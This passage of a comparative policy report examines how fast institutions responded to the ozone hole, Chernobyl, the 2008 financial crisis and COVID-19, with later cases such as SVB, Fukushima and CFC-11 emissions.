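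That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that a loan would have been illegal. Section 13(3) did not then require a borrower to be solvent, and it left it to the Reserve Bank to judge whether the collateral was good enough. A day later, the Fed took more doubtful collateral from AIG, including insurance company shares that had no market price. Ball has the stronger legal case, though he could use years of evidence from investigators with subpoena power, and the officials had only a weekend to decide. He does not claim to know whether Lehman would have survived in the long run, only that even a slower collapse would have done less damage.

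Ball argues that the Fed had the legal authority to rescue Lehman, and that Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, made the decision to let it fail, although the law gave him no say over the Fed's loans. Critics had attacked Paulson for earlier rescues, and he reportedly said, "I can't be Mr. Bailout". Ball adds that officials did not foresee how much damage the bankruptcy would do. American Banker's *Fed officials found crisis tools lacking 2008 record shows* supports part of this account. It reports that on 16 September Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, said the Fed had had no choice because the Treasury did not want to put money in, and then called the decision "a calculated bet". He did not cite a lack of collateral in those remarks.

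Whoever is right, the dispute shows that an emergency power can fail either because the law doesn't cover the case or because officials are unwilling to use the power or unsure whether they can. Bernanke told the same meeting that he was "decidedly confused and very muddled" about when to intervene, and that the Fed had no agreed criteria, no public money behind it and no clear guidance from Congress. He wanted rules, settled before a crisis, on which firms the government would help and on what terms. Such rules would have acted as triggers and might have made the decision quicker, even if it had gone the same way.

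### What needed Congress

The Fed could lend, but it could not give banks capital to replace what they had lost. Only Congress could provide the public money for that. Paulson and Bernanke took the problem to congressional leaders on the evening of 18 September. Two days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft asking for up to $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets.

The Fed was waiting for the same bill. Its emergency loans filled the banking system with spare cash, which pushed the overnight interest rate below the Fed's target. The Fed could have prevented this by paying banks interest on the cash they kept with it, but Congress had postponed that power until October 2011. Meanwhile the Treasury was borrowing the spare cash to take it out of the banking system. This borrowing was due to reach $400 billion that week, but the Treasury was getting closer to the legal limit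 on government debt. So even the Fed's power to lend was nearing limits that only Congress could remove. The bill brought the power to pay interest forward by three years.

On the morning of 29 September, Bernanke and his colleagues were planning for the bill's "anticipated passage". That afternoon the House rejected it by 228 votes to 205. Many voters were furious about rescuing bankers, and the election was five weeks away. The Dow Jones share index fell about 7 per cent that day. The Senate passed an amended version on 1 October, the House approved it by 263 to 171 on 3 October, and President George W. Bush signed it within hours.

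The rejection delayed the bill by only four days, and the fall in share prices probably helped to change some votes. Representatives had heard Paulson and Bernanke predict a disaster, but many waited to act until they could see some of it. Governments responded similarly in the pandemic, acting once hospitals were visibly filling up.

The debate also improved the law. The Treasury's draft covered only mortgage-related assets and would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Congress added oversight and allowed the Treasury to buy other financial instruments if that was necessary for stability. The Treasury soon used this broader authority when it dropped its original plan and bought shares in the banks instead.

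The bank in the earlier example shows why. Suppose its assets have fallen from $100 billion to $96 billion while it still owes $95 billion, leaving $1 billion of capital. If the Treasury buys $10 billion of its mortgage assets at their market price, the bank has more cash but still only $1 billion of capital. The Treasury could deliberately overpay, but that would be a gift to the shareholders, and pricing thousands of complicated securities would take weeks. If the Treasury instead buys $4 billion of new shares from the bank, the bank has $5 billion of capital again, and taxpayers own shares that may recover in value.

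Bernanke had already mentioned capital injections on 29 September as something the bill would allow. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would put up to $250 billion into banks, half of it into nine of the largest. It made the first payments on 28 October, 25 days after Congress passed the law. Congress had taken 13 days to pass it after receiving the draft. Preparing a plan for capital injections in advance would therefore have saved more time than a faster vote.

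Chatham House, a British research institute, uses the crisis as a model for responding to an AI emergency. It argues that governments reacted quickly because central banks, finance ministries and emergency powers already existed, and because concentrated authority let officials bypass the usual vetoes. It recommends building up AI safety institutes and negotiating agreements before a disaster. The Fed's record supports the point about existing institutions. The point about vetoes fits the Fed better than it fits the rescue law, which the House rejected once.

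Chatham House also says that experts understood how financial trouble spreads, so they could diagnose the crisis rapidly. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, by contrast, found that key officials were "ill prepared", did not fully understand the connections between firms, and made the panic worse by rescuing some firms and not others. It also found that regulators had ample powers before the crisis and chose not to use them. KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis report concludes* (2011) notes that the commission's six Democrats backed these findings and its four Republicans dissented. But the transcripts from August 2007 and September 2008 support the finding about poor understanding, since officials kept saying how little they knew.

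Congress later removed some of the powers that had allowed the fastest responses. The rescue law barred the Treasury from using the exchange-rate fund to guarantee money market funds again, a ban that Congress had to suspend in 2020. In 2010, Congress prohibited the Fed from using section 13(3) to rescue a single failing firm, as it had done for Bear Stearns and AIG. Both restrictions addressed a legitimate complaint that unelected officials had risked public money without a vote.

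## International rules after each crisis

Governments also negotiated international rules after each of the four crises. Most of these rules came too late to help in the crisis that prompted them, so their value depends on how much they help in the next one. The Montreal Protocol is an exception because ozone loss builds up over decades. Governments signed it while the ozone hole was still growing, early enough to prevent much of the damage.

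The table gives times in rounded months, counted from the explosion at Chernobyl, the *Nature* paper of May 1985, the failure of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, or the day the WHO heard of the outbreak in Wuhan.

| Rule | Crisis | Months to agreed text | Months to entry into force | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Chernobyl | 5 (September 1986) | 6 (October 1986) | Depends on the next accident |
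| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Chernobyl | 98 (June 1994) | 126 (October 1996) | Hard to measure |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone hole | 28 (September 1987) | 44 (January 1989) | Ozone-depleting gases over Antarctica decline from about 2000, after 15 years |
| G20 action plan | Financial crisis | 2 (November 2008) | No legal force | Works only through later rules |
| Basel III bank rules | Financial crisis | 27 (December 2010) | 52 (first stage, January 2013) | Full capital standard due after 124 months (January 2019) |
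| Amended International Health Regulations | COVID-19 | 53 (June 2024) | 69 (September 2025) | Depends on the next pandemic |
| Pandemic Agreement | COVID-19 | 65 (May 2025) | Not yet in force | None yet |

These figures depend on the starting point. The Montreal Protocol took 13 years if counted from 1974, when Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs. Basel III took 40 months instead of 27 if counted from the freeze of August 2007.

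### Why some texts came quickly

After Chernobyl, government experts met in Vienna and drafted the Early Notification Convention in about four weeks. They were quick partly because much of the content already existed. In January 1985 the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on what governments should tell each other when radioactive material might cross a border.

The treaty also required little. A state that has an accident must tell the countries the accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA, when and where it happened and what the state knows about the release. The treaty does not regulate how anyone builds or runs a reactor. It needed only three states to agree to be bound, and took effect 30 days later.

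Governments took far longer to agree on rules for the safety of the reactors themselves. The Convention on Nuclear Safety came more than eight years after the explosion, and it leaves detailed standards to each state. Its main tool is a national report that every member submits for the others to review.

In the financial crisis, governments again used forums they already had. Finance ministers and central bankers from the G20, a group of large economies, had been meeting since 1999. In November 2008, two months after Lehman failed, the G20's heads of government met in Washington at the American president's invitation and agreed on a plan of almost 50 measures. The plan was a set of promises, so no parliament had to ratify it.

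One of those promises was to strengthen the rules on bank capital. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors that had written these rules since the 1980s, finished Basel III in December 2010. For a bank with $100 billion of assets, adjusted for risk, the old rules required as little as $2 billion of common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first. The new rules require $4.5 billion, plus a $2.5 billion buffer that a bank can use in bad times if it limits its dividends. The committee gave banks until 2019 to reach the full amount because banks that must raise capital quickly in a weak economy may cut their lending instead.

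Having an existing forum does not guarantee a fast response. When COVID-19 began, governments already had the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's members vote, and a set of health regulations to amend, but amending them took 53 months. Most of that time passed before formal negotiations began in late 2022. The amendments then applied automatically, a year after formal notification, to every state that had not rejected them. This avoided a slow round of ratifications, but governments could still opt out, and the United States did so in July 2025.

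CFCs were easier to regulate because a few chemical companies made nearly all of them, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Governments could therefore control production at a limited number of factories instead of policing millions of refrigerators. Spray cans could use cheap hydrocarbon gases or a simple pump instead. Substitutes for refrigerants were less ready, but the large producers were well placed to develop and sell them. By 1986 American producers accepted international limits, partly because a treaty, unlike a domestic law, would also bind their foreign competitors.

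### Did the ozone hole cause the Montreal Protocol?

Governments had done much of the work toward restricting CFCs before they knew about the ozone hole. Scientists discovered the hole in 1985 and governments restricted CFCs two years later, which fits the popular account that the discovery led to the restrictions.

In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and Sweden, Norway and Canada introduced similar bans around the same time. They acted on the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, before anyone had measured a loss. The bans showed that a major use of CFCs could be eliminated at little cost. But most countries had no ban, and manufacturers everywhere were using more CFCs in refrigeration and foam, and to clean electronics.

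Talks on a treaty began in 1982 under the United Nations Environment Programme and led to the Vienna Convention, which governments adopted on 22 March 1985, eight weeks before the *Nature* paper. According to Down To Earth's *Earth’s protective layer on track to return to 1980s levels* (2025), the convention recognised ozone depletion as a global problem and set up a framework for research, observation and scientific assessment. It contained no limits on CFCs because governments could not agree on them. The countries that had banned CFC spray cans wanted others to do the same, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its producers little because they had capacity to spare. The governments did ask for further work on a protocol, which they hoped to adopt in 1987, so the timetable that led to Montreal was set before the discovery of the hole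 was published.

The cause of the ozone hole was also still unproven when negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. NASA had not yet reported the results of its aircraft campaign over Antarctica, and the models the negotiators relied on did not predict a hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* that the hole had not influenced the negotiations. Bhartia and McPeters also say it arguably had no direct influence on the signing.

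Even so, governments that could not agree on limits in March 1985 did agree on them in September 1987. Publicity may have helped. In August 1985 Rowland saw NASA's satellite map of the hole at a meeting in Salzburg and passed a copy to the *New York Times*, which published it on 7 November. Similar images soon appeared all over the world. But the chemical industry had also changed its position, and CFC production was growing again after a lull. Nobody can separate these influences cleanly. Most likely the hole made agreement easier, but governments would have reached some kind of treaty at about the same time without it.

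The evidence that the ozone hole caused the later amendments is much stronger. The 1987 text required industrial countries to cut their CFC use by only half by the end of the 1990s. After the aircraft campaign showed that chlorine was responsible for the hole, governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. Bhartia and McPeters have no doubt that the discovery of the hole helped the public and policymakers accept the phase-out, which affected an industry worth billions of dollars.

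The 28 months in the table therefore cover only the later part of a negotiation that lasted more than five years. They are poor evidence of how fast governments can write a treaty in response to a surprise.

### Speed and obligation

Governments agreed fastest on the texts that require the least, the G20 plan and the Early Notification Convention. Slow negotiations do not necessarily produce strong duties, though. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took eight years and sets no detailed standards. The Pandemic Agreement took more than five years and explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Basel III sets precise numbers, but they bind a bank only after its own country adopts them.

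Only the Montreal Protocol combined a fairly quick agreement with binding numerical cuts. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Governments could accept strict terms because the costs fell mainly on a few industries that had other products to sell. How much an obligation costs and who pays probably explain the speed of these negotiations better than the severity of the crisis does.

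Had the Early Notification Convention been in force at the time of the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government would have had to inform its neighbours "forthwith". But the treaty sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for silence, and it leaves a government to judge for itself whether an accident could matter to another state. It would not have helped the residents of Pripyat, because it covers only what governments tell each other and the IAEA.

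The amended health regulations have a similar gap. The divided emergency committee of January 2020 had asked for an intermediate level of alert, but the amendments added a higher one, the "pandemic emergency". An equally unsure committee would still face the same yes-or-no choice. The new level could help later in an outbreak, since it gives the word "pandemic" the formal meaning it lacked in February 2020.

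Higher capital requirements would have helped more directly, although they would not have prevented every run on a solvent bank.

### The unfinished annex on pathogens

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind any country yet because governments left the hardest part, Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, for an annex. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. Then 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

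The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return would get a fair share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to be able to access the sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that if nobody knows which company used a sequence, nobody can make that company share what it develops.

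Negotiators missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026, and asked for another year. They failed to reach consensus in July. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that in September they were still discussing which laboratories and databases should take part and how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Several delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. After another meeting in November, governments again promised to finish by the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they do, the text will be complete more than seven years after the WHO first heard of COVID-19.

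Poorer countries understandably want the terms settled before they share pathogens, because a country that has already handed one over has little left to bargain with. The delay may also weaken early warning less than it seems to. In January 2020, a sharing system could have saved at most nine days, the time between the sequencing of the virus in Wuhan and the publication of a genome. Such a system might do more to get vaccines to poorer countries sooner.

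### How long the ozone layer takes to recover

The Montreal Protocol came into force in January 1989. Ozone-depleting gases in the Antarctic stratosphere didn't begin to decline until around 2000, about 11 years later. By 2025 their levels had fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations' weather agency. NASA notes that CFCs are still leaking from old building insulation and landfills.

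The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if governments kept their policies in place. On that estimate, Antarctic ozone would recover about 77 years after the Montreal Protocol took effect.

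Recovery may take longer than that. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), a news report on findings by NASA and the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, says researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. That would make the lag 81 to 90 years. A year earlier, NASA had put the date around the late 2060s. Later in November 2026, Newsbomb's *Η τρύπα του όζοντος το 2026 και η πορεία προς το 2060* (2026), a Greek report on European satellite data, still gave the 2060s. The newer date may come from the 2026 assessment. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the assessment's executive summary is already out and the full report is due at the end of the year.

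The ozone layer will recover later partly because the Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that governments assumed only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape into the air. The actual share is now about 3.6 per cent, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), and reported use of these feedstocks rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 instead of falling as expected.

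Reimann and colleagues estimate that these emissions could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years (range 6 to 11), to about 2073. The 2022 assessment projected recovery there by 2040, which a seven-year delay would move only to 2047. The study probably dates recovery by the amount of ozone-depleting gas left in the stratosphere, whereas the assessment uses ozone itself, which also depends on temperature and other gases.

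The Protocol's members meet every year and can correct such mistakes, which is a form of adaptive planning. But corrections also have a decision lag. In November 2025 the members postponed a decision on feedstocks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

The Antarctic ozone hole averaged 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October 2026, the seventh largest in 48 years of records, according to Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026). The atmospheric waves that normally disturb the polar vortex were weak, so the vortex was unusually strong, and the cold air in which chlorine destroys ozone covered a larger area and lasted longer. The hole's size is therefore not evidence that the treaty has stopped working.

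Ozone loss was also less severe than in the worst years. Balloon instruments at the South Pole recorded a minimum of 105 Dobson units, compared with a record low of 92 in 2006. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much ozone-depleting gas as in 2000.

The weather had the opposite effect in 2025, when the hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). Judged by a single season, the Protocol would have looked like a success in 2025 and a failure in 2026. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by looking for the pattern of recovery that models predict in each month and at each height, which natural swings are unlikely to produce. They found that pattern in satellite data from 2005 onwards,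 so researchers needed well over a decade of measurements to confirm statistically that the treaty was working.

Such checks depend on continued monitoring, and the network still has gaps, especially in the Global South. In November 2026, the Protocol's members met in Kigali and agreed on a $695 million fund to help developing countries comply over the next three years. The Ozone Secretariat reported that they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations and made no decision on them.

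## Why some responses were faster than others

In the four crises, the time from the start of the harm to a strong measure ranged from a day and a half to 13 years. The table covers one major measure per crisis: the Montreal Protocol, the evacuation of Pripyat, the payment of public capital to American banks, and the British lockdown. Officials took narrower measures sooner in some of the crises, such as the Fed's loans of August 2007, so these totals can be longer than response latency in the strict sense.

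| | Ozone hole | Chernobyl | Financial crisis | COVID-19 in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Antarctic ozone begins to fall, about 1975 | Explosion, 26 April 1986 | Money markets freeze, 9 August 2007 | First reported case, 12 December 2019 |
| Detection lag | 8 years | Minutes | 406 days, including reporting | 12 days |
| Reporting lag | 19 months | 18½ hours | Counted above | 12 days |
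| Decision lag | 28 months | 4 hours | 26 days | 78 days |
| Implementation lag | 16 months | 14 hours | 14 days | Same day |
| Total | 13 years | 36½ hours | 446 days | 102 days |
| Speed of the harm | A third of spring ozone lost in about nine years | Iodine-131 halves in eight days | Lehman lost nearly all its cash in a week | Infections double about every three days |

The financial figures combine detection and reporting because officials noticed the freeze within hours but took 406 days to conclude that banks needed capital and to tell Congress.

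Most of the delay came at different stages in different crises. Detection accounted for 60 per cent of the ozone delay, reporting for 51 per cent of the delay at Pripyat, and the decision for 76 per cent of the British delay. In the financial crisis, detection and reporting together accounted for 91 per cent. Better instruments would have cut years from the response to ozone loss over Antarctica, but would have saved almost no time at Chernobyl.

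The totals are also a poor guide to success unless they are compared with the speed of the harm. The ozone response took about 3,000 times as long as the evacuation of Pripyat, yet it prevented much of the damage, while children near Chernobyl had already taken in iodine-131 by the time the buses came. Ozone over Halley fell by about a third in nine years, so a 30-day delay meant a further loss of roughly 0.3 percentage points. If an infection doubles every three days, the same delay turns 100 cases into about 100,000. A warning about milk that came 30 days late could have prevented only 7 per cent of a child's dose, and Lehman could not have survived 30 days once its lenders began to withdraw their money.

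Comparing responses to the same kind of crisis at different dates is therefore more useful than comparing an ozone treaty with an evacuation, because the latter comparison cannot show which institution worked better.

### The Federal Reserve in March 2020

When the pandemic reached the United States, investors sold almost everything they could for cash, and companies struggled to borrow. The Fed cut its main interest rate on 3 March 2020 and again on Sunday 15 March, bringing it close to zero in 12 days. In the earlier financial crisis, the Fed took 15 months to get from its first cut to the same level, from September 2007 to December 2008.

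The Federal Reserve also brought back four emergency lending programmes it had invented in 2008. The New York Fed's *Federal Reserve 13(3) Facilities Announced during COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) gives their announcement dates.

| Who the programme helped | Announced in 2008 | Announced in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers in government securities | 16 March | 17 March |
| Money market funds | 19 September | 18 March |
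| Companies that borrow for a few weeks or months | 7 October | 17 March |
| Lenders to consumers and small businesses | 25 November | 23 March |

The Fed's announcements were spread over 254 days in 2008 and six days in 2020. Economists at the New York Fed attributed the difference to the alarming speed of the 2020 shock and to experience in a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. By 2020, the Fed's staff knew these tools and could set them up faster.

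The programmes that the Fed had to invent in 2020 support that explanation. The Fed opened its old programme for securities dealers three days after announcing it. It first mentioned a new lending programme for small and medium-sized companies on 23 March, but published the terms on 9 April and opened it only in July. The same officials were working in the same emergency, so fresher memories or greater urgency cannot explain the difference. The new programme did take longer partly because lending to thousands of companies is harder than lending to a few dozen dealers.

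*The COVID-19 Crisis and the Federal Reserve's Policy Response* (Clarida, Duygan-Bump and Scotti, 2021) explains that the law became stricter in 2010, and the Fed has since needed the Treasury secretary's approval for emergency lending. In Axios' *Jay Powell* (2020), an admiring article about the Fed's chairman, one commentator argued that this requirement made the Fed faster, because it could now point to the administration if anyone criticised its risks. The Treasury also agreed to bear the first losses on seven of the nine emergency programmes, and before the end of March 2020 Congress had provided at least $454 billion to back them, whereas Bernanke had complained in 2008 that he had no public money behind him.

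Another explanation, unrelated to learning, is that the 2020 crisis was easier to understand. In 2007 officials could not tell whether banks were short of cash or insolvent, and European central banks saw their own situation differently from the Fed. In 2020 all the major central banks felt they were in broadly similar positions, according to *Responses of International Central Banks*. Everyone could see why restaurants were empty, and no banker was to blame for it, so a rescue was easier to defend. This probably explains a good part of the faster decision, but less of the faster implementation, which still needed contracts, staff and rules.

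Clarida was the Fed's vice chair at the time, so his praise for its "dispatch" is not independent. Some economists accept that the Fed kept markets stable but think it could have done so without the emergency programmes. They also think elected politicians should decide which companies and cities get credit.

### Three days in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, then the 16th largest bank in the United States, served mainly technology companies. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 that the government insures. The bank had invested the deposits largely in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of these securities at a loss and wanted to raise capital.

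The run began the next day. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more on Friday 10 March, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. State officials closed the bank that morning. By Sunday evening the government had guaranteed every deposit there and at Signature Bank, which had failed that day. The Fed had also created a programme offering other banks loans of up to a year. Both failed banks reopened on Monday under government control.

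The government could act over a weekend because it did not need a new law. Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023) that the agencies used the exception for dangerous bank failures that they had first used for Wachovia in 2008, the Fed's emergency lending power, and $25 billion from the Treasury's exchange-rate fund. They worked on the guarantee and the lending programme at the same time and exchanged drafts.

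But the harm had become faster too. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008, a little over $1 billion a day. Silicon Valley Bank lost over 30 times that daily average in one day. The rescue came too late to save Silicon Valley Bank, but it was meant to stop the run from spreading. It may well have done so, though GAO did not test the agencies' claim that more banks would have failed without it.

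The three-day response also followed a very slow one. Supervisors had issued six findings about the bank's access to cash in November 2021, 16 months before the run. By March 2023 the bank had 31 unresolved findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In August 2022 supervisors began drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but they were still working on it when the bank failed. The Fed's review attributes the delay partly to a habit of gathering more evidence and seeking consensus while the bank's condition worsened.

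In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers for intervention other than a fall in a bank's capital, which tends to show up late. Regulators considered other triggers but never added any. So the agencies had learned from 2008 how to contain a run, but not to act on the conditions that come before one. Containing a run with a guarantee may even make it harder to act early next time. The guarantee covered people who had deposited more than the insurance limit, at an estimated cost of $19.2 billion, to be recovered from other banks. Depositors who expect the same treatment again have less reason to care how their bank invests.

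### South Korea after MERS, Taiwan after SARS

South Korea's best-known success in 2020 was testing. In 2015 it had struggled with MERS, a deadlier coronavirus that infected 186 people there and killed 38. It had no approved test kits at the time, and hospitals had to work out which research products were accurate enough to use on patients. Afterwards the government created a procedure for approving tests in an emergency and set up a standing group of officials and private laboratory experts. According to *Preparing for the Pandemic*, it also revised the law on investigating outbreaks and improved the capacity of its investigators.

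South Korea tried out the new procedure in 2016, when the Zika virus was spreading abroad. Getting approved tests into private laboratories took about 60 days then, compared with ten in 2020. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known COVID-19 patients, officials called test makers to a meeting at Seoul's railway station. A laboratory specialist who attended recalled that the companies were told emergency approval was coming, "so hurry up and develop the kits" (Reuters, republished in The Japan Times, 2020). The government approved the first kit on 4 February, and 47 medical institutions started testing on 7 February. National capacity rose from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day.

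The United States is a useful comparison with South Korea because the two countries found their first cases within a day of each other. South Korea approved a commercial test kit 15 days after its first case, while American officials took 39 days to relax the rules on laboratories' own tests.

However, South Korea was no faster in 2020 than it had been with MERS, counting from the first patient. Both times, hospitals joined the testing about 18 days after the country reported its first case. In 2015, new cases were already beginning to fall by then. In 2020, hospitals joined 11 days before doctors found a patient linked to a church in the city of Daegu, where a large outbreak had begun, and laboratories could start testing some 9,000 church members almost at once. South Korea had improved by having far more capacity, with tests that had been checked, before it was needed, and latency in days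 doesn't measure that improvement.

Taiwan acted even earlier. It had 346 cases and 37 deaths from SARS, another coronavirus disease, in 2003, according to *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan*. Cheng, Li and Yang (2020), who worked for Taiwan's disease-control agency, recall that on 31 December 2019 its staff noticed social media reports of an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. Officials began health checks on board flights from Wuhan the same day, 20 days before Chinese experts confirmed that the virus spread between people.

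Taiwan's government had built a national command centre for outbreaks after SARS. It set up the central command for COVID-19 on 20 January, a day before it confirmed its first case, according to Taiwan CDC's *Prevention and Control of COVID-19 in Taiwan*. Stanford FSI's *How Taiwan Used Big Data, Transparency and a Central Command* puts the start in early January, perhaps because Taiwan CDC had formed a smaller response team on 2 January. The Stanford piece counts at least 124 separate measures within about five weeks.

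Some of Taiwan's equipment suited SARS better than COVID-19. *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation* notes that all of Taiwan's airports had had fever scanners since 2004. People with SARS mostly passed it on when they were visibly ill, but a scanner would miss many people spreading COVID-19. From 7 February, Taiwan barred foreigners who had recently been in mainland China and made returning residents stay at home for 14 days. These rules did not depend on symptoms, so they probably did more good than the scanners.

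Taiwan and South Korea may have responded quickly mainly because they are close to China, which gave their officials an obvious reason to expect the virus within days. Sceptics point out that arrivals are easier to control there, since Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed to ordinary travellers. That may matter less, because Britain is also an island and responded more slowly.

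### The evacuation at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck north-eastern Japan at 14:46, and the reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shut down automatically. Nuclear fuel stays hot after a shutdown and needs cooling, but the tsunami flooded the plant's generators, and the operators lost the electricity they needed to cool it. At 20:50 the prefecture told people within two kilometres to leave, and at 21:23 the national government ordered everyone within three kilometres to do so. The national order came less than seven hours after the earthquake, whereas the decision to evacuate Pripyat took 22½ hours.

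Japan had a better rule for when to evacuate than the Soviet rules of 1963, which required officials to wait for high radiation readings. After a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura in 1999, Japan passed a law that required operators to report certain failures at once, including loss of emergency cooling, and let the prime minister order an evacuation because of them. At Fukushima, the people nearest the plant had about 18 hours to get away between the evacuation order and the first explosion.

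The comparison still makes Japan's response look better than it should, because a reactor that has lost its cooling gives some hours of warning, while the one at Chernobyl exploded within moments of going wrong. Japan had also learned at least as much from its own accident 12 years before as from Chernobyl.

The evacuation was much less orderly. The government's emergency centre near the plant had lost power and most of its communications, and many residents had not heard about the accident when the order came. Officials widened the zone to ten kilometres early the next morning and to 20 that evening, so some families had to move more than once.

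The wider zone contained several hospitals and nursing homes. Staff and rescuers had to move bedridden people without enough suitable vehicles, and some patients from Futaba Hospital spent many hours on buses with hardly any medical care. At least 50 patients and elderly residents died during the evacuation or soon after it. The United Nations' committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation from the accident.

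Nobody knew on 12 March how much radiation would escape, and the evacuation helped keep residents' doses low, so these deaths do not show that the government should have left everyone where they were. But Japan had prepared to order an evacuation quickly without preparing to move people who could not walk. For frail patients, a long bus journey was an immediate and fairly predictable danger, and a greater one than some extra days in a solid building. Many of the patients who died would probably have lived if they had stayed indoors until ambulances and nurses were ready, provided that someone had kept the hospitals staffed and supplied.

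### The return of CFC-11

From 2010, the Montreal Protocol banned the production of CFC-11, one of the main chemicals behind the ozone hole. Old insulating foam still leaks it, so emissions should have kept falling slowly. Instead they rose from about 2013. They averaged about 56,000 tonnes a year between 2008 and 2012 and about 70,000 tonnes in the years after 2013 (NOAA, 2021).

In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported the rise. Members of the treaty called for immediate action, and China announced stricter enforcement and more inspections (NOAA, 2021). In 2019, emissions were back down to about 52,000 tonnes. Governments only had to enforce an existing rule this time, whereas after the 1985 *Nature* paper they took 44 months to bring a treaty into force.

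Better instruments also helped. Two independent networks measure the gas at 13 remote sites around the world, and both recorded the change. Stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China, then let researchers trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mostly to two provinces.

Even so, the report came about five years after the rise began. That is half the ten years between the start of the ozone decline and the *Nature* paper, but it is a long time for a gas that two networks were measuring continuously. As with the ozone hole, people spent part of the delay checking. Montzka had already spoken about the uneven decline at two scientific meetings in 2016, with titles about whether ozone recovery had hit a bump or the movement of air had changed. Winds affect such readings, and accusing somebody of breaking the treaty required good evidence.

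The fall in emissions may not be entirely a response to the report. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 dropped in eastern China one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 itself, which suggests that production there was already declining in 2017 or 2018. Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, far too little to explain the earlier increase in emissions. Eastern China accounts for about 60 per cent of the later global drop, give or take 30 points, and researchers have not been able to locate the rest because of gaps in the monitoring network.

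A five-year response was tolerable here because the harm was slow. The unreported production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to foams and other products, which will leak for decades. Yet NOAA expects it to raise atmospheric chlorine by less than 2.5 per cent, as long as production stays down.

### When experience did not help

In September 2020 the British government had nearly everything it had lacked in February, including mass testing, a weekly survey of infections, emergency laws, and ministers who had been through the first wave. On 21 September its scientific advisers proposed a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, among other measures. Ministers instead ordered pubs to close early each night, and later restricted the worst-affected regions. England's second lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days after the advice.

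In March, the first lockdown began only ten days after the discovery of how far the virus had spread. The virus spread more slowly in the autumn, however. The national statistics office estimated that one person in 500 in England had it in mid-September and one in 90 at the end of October, which implies a doubling time of about 16 days. Measured in doublings, the government was therefore about as late in the autumn as in March, with a delay of nearly three compared with a little over three.

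Memories of a recent crisis can slow a decision as well as speed it up, depending on what people remember. In her second report, Hallett criticised the delay before the second lockdown, which could not be blamed on late detection. Ministers had seen what the first lockdown did to businesses and schools, and some hoped that regional measures would be enough. That hope was reasonable in September but weak by mid-October.

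Canada is a second awkward case. SARS killed more than 40 people there in 2003, compared with 37 counted in Taiwan, and Canada created a national public health agency as a result. But it kept its borders open to most foreign travellers until 18 March 2020, nearly six weeks after Taiwan barred recent visitors to mainland China.

### What a handful of comparisons can prove

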